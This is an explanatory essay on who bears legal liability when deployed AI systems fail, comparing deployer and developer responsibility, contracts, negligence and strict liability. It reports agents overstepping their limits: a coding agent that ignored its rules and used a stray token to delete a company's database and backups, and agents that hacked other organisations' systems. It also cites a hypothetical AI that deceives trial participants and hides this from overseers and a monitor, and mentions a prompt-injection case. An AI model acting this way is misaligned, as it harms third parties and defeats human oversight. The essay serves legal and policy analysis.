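# Who answers for an AI system when something goes wrong

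## Three ways to obtain an AI system, and what it means to answer for one

Answering for an AI system means taking on the work and cost when it fails. Somebody has to restore the service, find out what happened, compensate the people it hurt and change the system so that the failure does not happen again. Who does each of these depends partly on the law and partly on how the organisation using the system obtained it.

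An AI system consists of a model and the software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a company has adjusted on training data until they turn requests into useful output. The surrounding software is ordinary code that feeds the model instructions and data and connects it to tools such as a calendar or a payment service. Different companies often supply these parts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these companies. Starting from 36 providers of large models, they collected over 13,000 public documents from the past four years and used a language model to extract the business relationships in them. The resulting network contains about 9,700 actors, from chip makers and data-labelling firms to cloud companies, application builders and customers. They call an organisation upstream of another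 if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. The map is most complete near the big model providers because the search started from them.

With so many parties involved, it is seldom clear who is responsible for a failure. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting or running a business, and users found it saying that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the model generated this answer without anyone at City Hall having written code for it. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes what usually happens after a failure: the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the team that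 built the application blames the model.

### One appointment assistant, obtained three ways

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to handle appointments. Patients write to it in ordinary language, and it checks the clinic's calendar and books, moves or cancels appointments. When it goes wrong, who answers for it depends largely on who holds five things: the model's weights; the standing instructions that tell the model its job, which engineers call a system prompt; the logs of what went in, what came out and which tools the assistant used; the tool permissions, which determine whether the assistant may only read the calendar or may also write to it and delete from it; and the off switch.

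Suppose first that the clinic buys access to a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The clinic's IT staff write a small program that forwards each patient's message to the model and acts on the reply. The weights stay on the computers of the developer or of a cloud company that hosts the model. The clinic writes the instructions and decides what the assistant may do to the calendar. The clinic can log every message and every calendar change, while the vendor keeps its own copy of inputs and outputs for as long as its policy provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements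 under which, by default, they stored nothing. The clinic can switch the assistant off by no longer sending requests, and the developer can do so by no longer answering them.

If the clinic instead downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines, it holds all five things itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss such cases, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) includes a working table of what each party controls. According to the table, a developer can cut off a customer who reaches the model through an API, but not one who has already downloaded the weights. The developer also can't read the clinic's logs or push a correction into the clinic's copy. The clinic doesn't get the developer's knowledge of how the model came to be as it is, beyond whatever documentation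 the developer chose to publish. If the clinic runs the open model on rented cloud machines, the cloud company can also shut the model off, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* singles out this set-up as one where it is especially hard to say who should pay.

The clinic may instead hire an integrator, which picks a model, writes the instructions, connects the calendar and, in many cases, runs the finished assistant. According to IMDA, such a firm controls, among other things, the system's design, the choice of tools and the points at which a human must approve an action. The firm does not control how far the customer relies on the output or the quality of the data the customer supplies. The developer holds the weights if the integrator uses a closed API, but the integrator holds them if it runs an open-weight model. With a closed API, the clinic may depend on a developer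 it has never had contact with. The clinic may also know little about the system's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that separate members of the supply chain tend to keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, so it does not reach the user.

| | Closed API model | Self-hosted open weights | System from an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
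| Weights | Developer or its cloud host | Clinic | Developer or integrator, depending on the model |
| Instructions | Clinic | Clinic | Integrator |
| Logs | Clinic and developer, each its own part | Clinic | Mostly integrator; developer too if the model is closed |
| Tool permissions | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic grants access, integrator configures it |
| Off switch | Clinic and developer | Clinic | Integrator; clinic, by withdrawing calendar access; developer if the model is closed |

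The clinic appears in the permissions row in every case. Microsoft, writing as a vendor, similarly tells its customers that they remain in charge of usage policies, review processes, and identity and access, whichever way they buy AI. The other rows are simplified. One company can fill several roles at once, and an integrator may hand the instructions and logs over to the clinic after building the system.

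### Four duties

Suppose the assistant misreads a batch of messages and cancels forty appointments. One was a follow-up for a patient whose condition worsens while she waits for a new date.

The most urgent duty is to restore the service by stopping the assistant, reinstating the bookings and getting people seen. A receptionist with an off switch and Sunday's backup of the calendar could do most of this without understanding what went wrong. If the developer had an outage, though, the clinic could only wait or use the telephone. Without a backup, stopping the assistant is not enough, as one company learned when a coding agent deleted its production database.

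Explaining the failure is harder. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, including recent changes, and details of the tools, such as their versions and any errors they returned. In the clinic's case, the log might show a patient's message and the cancellation that followed. But investigators would need the developer's files to learn whether it had changed the model over the weekend, and the calendar supplier's files to learn whether the calendar had returned a misleading error. Outsiders often can't get this kind of information. When researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data, the public advisories described what happened but left out the material that would show how and why the assistant had complied.

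Compensating the injured requires money and an obligation to pay it, but no technical access, so the party that pays may be one that could not have prevented or explained the failure. English law has a close example in NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a lawyer on the taskforce's expert group, reports the taskforce's view that a trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability for a defective AI tool by showing that the defect was a third-party developer's fault.

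The last duty is to change the system, and who can do that depends on what needs changing. Only a party with the weights can retrain the model. Whoever writes the instructions can rewrite them, and the clinic can take away the system's permission to cancel. IMDA's group noted that model developers have the most control over a system's baseline tendencies but see little of where it is used, while the parties closer to the patient know more about its use but can do less to change the model.

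With an integrator involved, the receptionist might restore the service, the integrator might explain the failure as far as its logs allow, and the clinic might compensate the patient. Only the developer could retrain the model, and it might never hear of the incident. Meeting one of these responsibilities does not meet the other three. Lawyers similarly distinguish liability, which concerns who owes damages, from accountability in a wider sense. Financial regulators, for instance, expect a bank's board to remain accountable for AI-driven decisions, but Solicitors Journal cautioned in August 2026 that this expectation does not determine where legal liability falls.

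### What the law can make someone do

An AI system is not a legal person, so any legal duty has to fall on a human being or an organisation. These duties come mainly from contract, which covers duties that people take on by agreement, and tort, which covers duties that the law imposes whether or not anyone agreed to them, such as the duty to drive with care.

A contract for the appointment assistant would typically deal in four kinds of promise. Say the clinic pays an integrator £2,000 a month. A *warranty* might state that the assistant will work as its manual describes; if it does not, the clinic has a claim for breach. An *indemnity* might oblige the integrator to defend the clinic against certain claims by others and to pay what they cost. A *service-level agreement*, or SLA, might set a target of 99.9 per cent availability, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, with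 a *service credit* of perhaps 10 per cent, or £200 off the next bill, if the integrator misses it. On the Monday of the cancellations the assistant was available all day, so the SLA would yield nothing. And a *liability cap* might limit what the integrator can owe to the last twelve months' fees. If the patient's injury costs the clinic £150,000 and the integrator is wholly to blame, the cap lets the clinic recover £24,000, unless the contract puts that kind of loss outside it. (These figures are invented; the terms that vendors really offer vary a good deal.)

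Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it, a rule lawyers call *privity*. Contractual duties exist because the parties agreed to them, and the patient agreed to nothing with the integrator or the developer, so she cannot sue on the warranty. She did not accept the cap either, although IMDA's group thought that contracts and disclaimers along the chain might still affect whether a court finds that a supplier owed a duty to someone like her. If the clinic's contract is with the integrator and the integrator's is with the developer, the clinic also generally cannot enforce the developer's promises. A loss then has to be claimed up the chain one contract at a time, and any cap along the way can reduce the amount recovered.

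A person without a contract usually relies on the tort of negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. The exact way the harm came about need not have been foreseeable. A clinic could not have predicted that its assistant would misread those particular messages, but anyone can foresee that a patient who misses an appointment may get worse.

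Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it took reasonable care. IMDA's group considered a hypothetical in which Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into the server, disrupts the provider's business and exposes strangers' files. Alice had told the assistant to ask before doing anything drastic, and the provider had industry-standard security. The group thought that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care and the incident could still have happened. If so, a negligence claim fails and the strangers bear their own losses. Under strict liability, some party pays them and may then try to recover a share from the others.

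The most familiar strict rule is product liability, which makes suppliers pay for harm from defective products. American law recognises defects of design, manufacture and warning (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). The rule is not fully strict for design defects, because courts may compare the product with alternative designs, which comes close to asking whether the supplier took enough care. Software is hard to classify because it resembles both a product and a service, and harm from services usually leads to a negligence inquiry. The UK's strict regime covers AI inside a physical object such as a robot, but probably not an assistant that is purely software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into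 national law.

### What counts as a change in behaviour

Does making someone answerable change how AI systems behave, or does it only settle who pays? The question is ambiguous because "behaviour" can mean quite different things.

It can mean the model's dispositions, that is, what the weights tend to produce from a given input. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was far from obvious even to OpenAI. Its best hypothesis was that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the flattery.

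It can also mean what the whole system does, given the instructions, software and permissions around the model. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A fault of that kind can be fixed by editing text, without retraining the model.

Or it can mean the firms' conduct, such as how long a developer tests before release, whether an integrator reads its logs, and whether the clinic keeps a receptionist by the phone.

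Changing one of these does not necessarily change the others. If the clinic withdraws the permission to cancel, the wrongful cancellations stop immediately, but the model still misreads messages, and another clinic that uses it with full permissions faces the same risk as before. If the developer trains the fault away, customers who use the new version through the API get a different model, but a clinic running last year's download keeps the old one until somebody installs the new weights. A firm that responds to a claim by buying insurance or rewording its disclaimers changes its conduct but not the model or the system.

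This matters for the usual argument for liability, which is that it deters harm as well as compensating for it. According to Axios, the threat of having to pay gives companies a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. That incentive acts on people and firms, and it changes the model's dispositions only if several steps follow. The firm has to test more because it expects to pay, the tests have to find the fault, someone who holds the weights has to retrain the model, and the retrained model has to show the fault less often. Any of these steps can fail, most obviously when the party that pays does not have the weights.

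When a party has to answer for a failure, or expects to, this may change the model's dispositions, the system around it or the firms' conduct. To check for a change in dispositions, one would give the old and new models the same inputs and compare the results. Evidence of changes to the surrounding system is in change logs and permission settings, and evidence of changes in the firms' conduct is in their contracts, staffing and test records. It is hardest to establish whether a change would have happened anyway, since a company may well repair an embarrassing fault even if no legal claim is likely.

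## The view that the organisation using the system should answer

On this view, the clinic answers for the forty cancelled appointments because it put the assistant to work. It chose the task, connected the calendar and let cancellations take effect before a receptionist had checked them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) states the position this way: "The deployer owns the deployment; the model is a component inside it."

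### Control over use

The developer of a general-purpose model sells it to clinics, law firms and game studios, and can't foresee everything they will do with it. The developer doesn't know that one of the forty appointments was a follow-up for a patient who was getting worse, but the clinic does, or could find out from its own records. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) notes that the deployer decides which tasks an agent gets, which systems and credentials it can reach, who approves that scope and who watches. Suppose a sales team lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to clean up duplicate entries. The agent wrongly merges the entries of two different customers, and one customer's history is lost. Hennis, who writes for a training firm, holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging itself, and the sales team responsible for the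 untested instruction and for granting write access without a review step. The EU's AI Act already contains part of this idea, since it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent people.

A deployer can use this kind of control without understanding the model. In late April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. While trying to fix a problem with a login credential in a test environment, the agent found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file. It used the token to erase the storage holding the database, which also deleted the backups, all in about nine seconds. PocketOS could have kept the token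 out of the agent's reach, which would have prevented the loss whatever the model's dispositions were. The cloud provider could also have helped, because its platform carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

This view resembles an older legal rule, *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The test is whether the employer controls how the work is done as well as its result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the comparison is weaker when an agent chooses whether, when and in what order to act, but that a deployer probably still has enough control if it can configure, constrain and terminate the agent. A clinic running open weights can do all three, but if an integrator built and runs the assistant, the clinic may be able to do little more than withdraw access to the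 calendar.

### Pricing the risk in the contract

If the clinic and its vendor can agree on a price for the assistant, they can also agree on who bears the loss when it fails. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, leaves the split between developer and deployer to contract law because both are probably corporations that can bargain before any harm occurs or settle afterwards.

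Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide to such contracts, sets out vendors' argument in negotiations that AI output is probabilistic and depends heavily on what the customer puts in and does with the result. A customer might supply flawed data to a sound financial model, or skip the human review it had agreed to carry out. Having to pay for every downstream consequence would make a vendor "an insurer of decisions it cannot control". Vendors also find open-ended liability hard to reconcile with their fees, particularly when the damage surfaces long after delivery.

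An invented example shows how far a vendor's liability could exceed its fees. A vendor charges each of 1,000 customers £24,000 a year, for a total of £24 million. Some customers are clinics, and each clinic has a one-in-500 chance per year of a failure that costs £5 million, an expected loss of £10,000. With unlimited liability, the vendor would have to raise a clinic's price by about 42 per cent just to cover that loss, and five such failures in one year would cost more than its whole revenue. Restaurants that use the same assistant to book tables might lose a few hundred pounds at worst. If the vendor can't tell its customers' risks apart, it has to spread the cost over all of them, and the restaurants subsidise the clinics. A liability cap keeps the basic price low, and a clinic that wants more protection can offer to pay more for a higher cap.

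This argument concerns only which business should bear the cost in the end. It is no reason to pay the patient less, since she is not a party to the contract.

### What Andrew Ferguson said

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes his reply. Ferguson said he would resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. Companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but he said that in many of these cases the audit trails showed the agents had done what people told them to do. He mentioned an online joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a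 website and is horrified when it does. In his view, "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson also thought it was too early for new laws and wanted to see first whether product liability and consumer protection law were enough.

Ferguson had taken a related position two years earlier, as a commissioner, when the FTC brought a case against Rytr. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could draft consumer reviews, among many other things, and the FTC accused it of giving customers the means to deceive people. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) pointed out that the complaint identified no published review that the tool had produced. On the FTC's theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be breaking the law too. He cited the Supreme Court's ruling on Betamax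 video recorders, which held that the maker was not liable for buyers' copyright infringement because the machine had substantial lawful uses. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should answer for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order by two votes to none (Parker Poe, 2025).

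The dissent helps a developer whose customers misuse its model. The Austin remarks favour developers less clearly. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents that broke into other organisations' systems, so a rule that whoever gives the instruction must answer would apply to OpenAI. The investigation that the FTC opened within days also concerns leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Hennis extends the reasoning to deployers because, inside a company that uses an agent, the instruction usually comes from the company's own staff. The extension is fair, but remarks at a conference have no legal force.

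The hammer comparison also covers fewer cases than it seems to. The rules at PocketOS forbade what the agent did, and nobody told the clinic's assistant to cancel those forty appointments. Anyone who holds the deployer responsible for harm it did not order must either point to its control over access or drop the requirement of fault.

### Liability without fault

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them itself. The author wrote it soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The author expects the party best able to prevent harm to invest in prevention if it must pay regardless of fault. If careful parties escape liability, it may instead invest in paperwork that makes it look careful. A commenter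 adds that negligence law can discourage testing. A company that tests a model, finds a risk and deploys the model anyway has produced evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. Under a no-fault rule, it pays whether or not it knew of the risk, so it no longer has that reason to avoid testing.

The rule would help people harmed by freely released models get compensation when they might otherwise get none. Suppose the clinic has downloaded a model from a developer on another continent that charged nothing for it and made no promises about it. The patient may have no practical way to pursue that developer. If she sues the clinic for negligence, it can argue that it took reasonable care and could not see the model's faults. Under the no-fault rule, the clinic would have to compensate her even if that were true. The post gives the examples of Google running Kimi, a Chinese open-weight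 model, on its own hardware, and a private individual running DeepSeek, another such model. Each would answer for whatever the model did.

In the post, however, "deploying" means running the model, not just using it. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's machines, Anthropic is liable. A clinic that only sends requests to a closed model would therefore seem not to be liable, and the author says in the discussion that the rule would apply to only a tiny percentage of users. So the proposal supports holding users responsible only when they host the model themselves. If an integrator hosts an open model for the clinic, the integrator would answer.

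The author also wants criminal liability, and where a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The proposal addresses a real difficulty. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the US Senate that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. Commenters on the post still found criminal liability excessive. One wrote that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten somebody. Another observed that American prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge a company over one employee's misconduct, so the rule would be harsher on AI than on people. These objections do not rule out civil liability. Owners of farm animals already pay for the damage their animals do, whether or not the owners were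 careless.

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution passed by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, asked the European Commission for a regulation on civil claims against operators of AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI*, the committee's draft reasoned that an operator controls a risk much as a car owner does, and should be strictly liable if the system is high-risk. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, then announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Bertolini's study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), has since argued again for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

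Naming one responsible party would also settle who takes the fault that people assign to the AI itself, which juries handle unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. Just over a third put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where the AI had been given fault, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. If people thought of the AI as the deployer's employee, all of that share should have gone to the deployer.

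### When the deployer cannot repair the model, bargain or pay

The clinic can't retrain a closed model, and few clinics employ anyone who could find a fault in open weights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people ordinarily hold the operator responsible for old cars, refrigerators and guns, but warns that with autonomous agents responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force. A vendor may also change a hosted model between uses, which doesn't happen with a tool like a hammer.

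Defenders of the view reply that the clinic can limit what the assistant may do. *Accountability Asymmetry* likewise argues that liability should lead to preventive controls, with light ones for a system that can only read and stronger ones for a system that can make changes. The clinic might require a receptionist to approve every cancellation, although she would then be doing some of the work the assistant was meant to save her. An assistant can also cause harm without any permissions, for example by wrongly telling a patient that she may eat before an operation. A company can be liable for such a statement, as Air Canada was for what its website chatbot told a customer.

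If an integrator is involved, the clinic may not know which permissions it should limit. Brinsa describes an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer had configured it to send without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, both the employer's decision about access and the developer's setting contributed to it.

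The clinic can also change supplier. If enough clinics leave a model that misreads messages, its developer loses revenue and has a reason to retrain it. This is the main way liability for deployers could change how the model tends to behave. But clinics would need to know how often each model misreads messages, and suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks. The pressure is weaker still with free open-weight models, because the developer loses no fee when a clinic stops using one.

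Changing supplier does not help much if all suppliers offer the same terms. Morgan Lewis reports that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, with the customer responsible for use; some vendors' terms make customers responsible for whatever their agents do. A clinic spending £2,000 a month is unlikely to get such terms rewritten. The freedom-of-contract argument is weakest here, since the clinic may have to accept the terms or do without the assistant.

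The deployer may also be unable to pay. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a victim loses $100,000 and is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant is also 1 per cent at fault, and another defendant is responsible for the remaining 98 per cent. If the rich defendant is a developer, the other is a bankrupt deployer, and each owes only its own share, the victim collects $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim recover the full amount due from any defendant at fault, she can collect $99,000 from the developer. If only deployers were liable, she would get nothing. Commenters on the no-fault proposal noted that people might exploit this by setting up a limited company with no assets to run the model. The usual reply is compulsory insurance, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests requiring high-risk agent providers to insure themselves or post a bond before they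 can obtain certification.

The last reply is that nobody has to deploy an AI system. Here it matters whether liability depends on fault. Suppose the assistant would save the clinic £30,000 a year in staff time and cost £24,000 in fees, with an expected £10,000 of harm to patients that reasonable care would not prevent. Under negligence, the clinic gains £6,000 a year and the patients bear the harm. Under a no-fault rule, the clinic would lose £4,000 a year, so it keeps the receptionist. But the clinic can only make this calculation if it knows roughly how often the assistant will fail, and the developer of a new model is more likely to know that than the clinic is.

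## The view that the model's developer should answer

Clinics can limit the harm a faulty model does, but only the developer of a closed model can retrain it, and the corrected version then reaches every clinic at once. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, argues for developer liability on the basis of this control. It says that the developers of the most powerful models alone decide on design, training data, testing and safeguards, yet use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a similar conclusion from research on who can prevent harm. An operator can prevent less harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does, so Trout would give developers more of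 the liability.

### When a fix is worth its cost

The economic argument depends on firms taking precautions that cost less than the liability they avoid. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 customers who each pay $120,000 a year. A fault in the model occasionally costs a customer $2 million. Retraining the model would cost $3 million and cut each customer's yearly chance of such a loss by one percentage point. The fix would last one year, because the developer will then replace the model.

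On average, the fix prevents ten failures and $20 million in losses. A developer that had to pay for those losses in full would spend the $3 million. But if its contracts cap what it owes each customer at a year's fees, as many real contracts do, ten failures would cost it only $1.2 million and its customers the other $18.8 million. Its liability would then give it no reason to make the fix.

The customers could pay for the fix themselves, at $3,000 each, and each would avoid an expected loss of $18,800. But they would have to know about the fault, and each would do best by letting the others pay, since everyone gets the retrained model. So the argument that businesses can price risks in their contracts works poorly for this kind of fault.

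The developer also has costs that the cap does not limit. Suppose half the customers that suffer a failure leave, each costing the developer $300,000 in future profit. Suppose also that one failure in ten injures an outsider, who wins $800,000 from the developer.

| Cost of leaving the fault in place | Calculation | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' claims, up to the cap | 10 × $120,000 | $1.2 million |
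| Lost customers | 5 × $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Outsiders' claims | 1 × $800,000 | $0.8 million |
| Total | | $3.5 million |

The fix is now worth its $3 million cost to the developer, but only narrowly. If the outsider had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the total would be $2.9 million and the developer would not fix the fault. It would also turn down a $4 million fix, even though that would still prevent $20 million in losses. A longer-lasting fix would be easier to justify, since three years of capped claims alone come to $3.6 million.

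### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed this argument in several papers. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he treats the risk from powerful AI as a negative externality, a cost that an activity puts on people outside it. The usual remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because governments can measure emissions, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil prefers liability for AI because it is hard to measure how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace a harm to a particular system once it has happened.

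Weil also thinks this liability should be strict. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when people are careful. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, fits that description better than using one does, because few companies train such models while a great many people use them.

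Under negligence, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have paid for the $3 million fix. A reasonable developer clearly would have, but the evidence needed to prove it is in the developer's files. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, calls this an impossible burden. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

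Negligence and strict liability differ most when nobody has invented the fix yet. Weil points out that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, and that no one yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that follows standard practice would owe nothing under negligence for a fault that standard practice can't remove. Under strict liability it would still have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to fund research into a fix. Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, raises the same doubt in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, writing that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

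In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses economic analysis to conclude that AI is largely like other products, so tort law should be refined rather than replaced. He proposes, among other refinements, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help injured people considerably, because they would no longer need to show that the developer could have chosen a better design.

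Even under strict liability, a claimant has to prove cause. The patient whose follow-up the assistant cancelled would have to show that the delay made her worse. Herbosch compares such cases with medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped, and notes that courts have found ways to decide them. The patient may also have to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the clinic's instructions or the calendar software. The malpractice comparison is less useful here, and she would need the logs to show where the fault lay.

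Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments can reward that benefit directly with grants, tax credits and prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps dangerous projects at least as much as safe ones.

### Harms larger than any firm can pay for

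Bankruptcy works much like a liability cap, because a developer can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion had a system with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss would be $100 million, a twentieth of that. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated.

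His answer is to make developers pay earlier, through *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation. He would use them when a system causes a harm small enough to pay for, in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers and an AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each participant would receive $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

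That is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples and that the doctrine normally requires malice or recklessness, although he thinks state courts or legislatures could change it. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), objects that the awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process and would send developers a noisy signal. The arithmetic supports the last objection, since a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent would award $200 million in all, while one that put it at 2 per cent would award $20 billion.

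Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because by then the system has already failed in a particular way. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation. But the award can change a developer's decision only if the developer predicts it before deploying the system, when it has no more information than the regulator. Trout would instead have the government insure these risks and charge developers based on how risky their systems are.

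Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if smaller accidents don't come before a catastrophe. Developers might also try to prevent only the smaller accidents. The developer of the clinical-trial system could stop it from recruiting participants, which would end the lawsuits but not reduce the system's tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

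A developer may be unable to pay even a moderate damages award, so Weil would require liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy affordable coverage nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. The requirement would also give a more cautious party a say if the developer's own managers underestimated the risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave that February, lists insurance, strict liability and punitive damages as the parts of his framework.

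Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested a model from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability and makes them insure up to that limit, while the public bears most of the remaining risk. Weil thinks this makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, the limit weakens the incentive to do so, as the cap in the software contract does. He adds that regulators can make up for this with rules for reactors, because they know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

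### Small developers, open weights and misuse

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, opposes leaving liability to the states. Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that Frazier fears a patchwork of rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. The invented example partly supports the second fear, even under a single national rule. For a developer with ten customers, the $3 million fix would prevent $200,000 in losses, so it would not be worth making. Under full liability, that developer would have to charge each customer $20,000 more, about 17 per cent, to cover the expected losses. The developer with 1,000 customers could make the fix for $3,000 per customer, or 2.5 per cent. But the small developer's customers face the greater risk under any rule, and the higher price would let them see it.

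The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm avoids the problem by covering very few companies. It applies strict liability only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Startups, university researchers, deployers and integrators are exempt. These limits protect small firms, but they also exclude nearly every failure an ordinary customer will experience, including forty cancelled appointments. The bill would also not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing.

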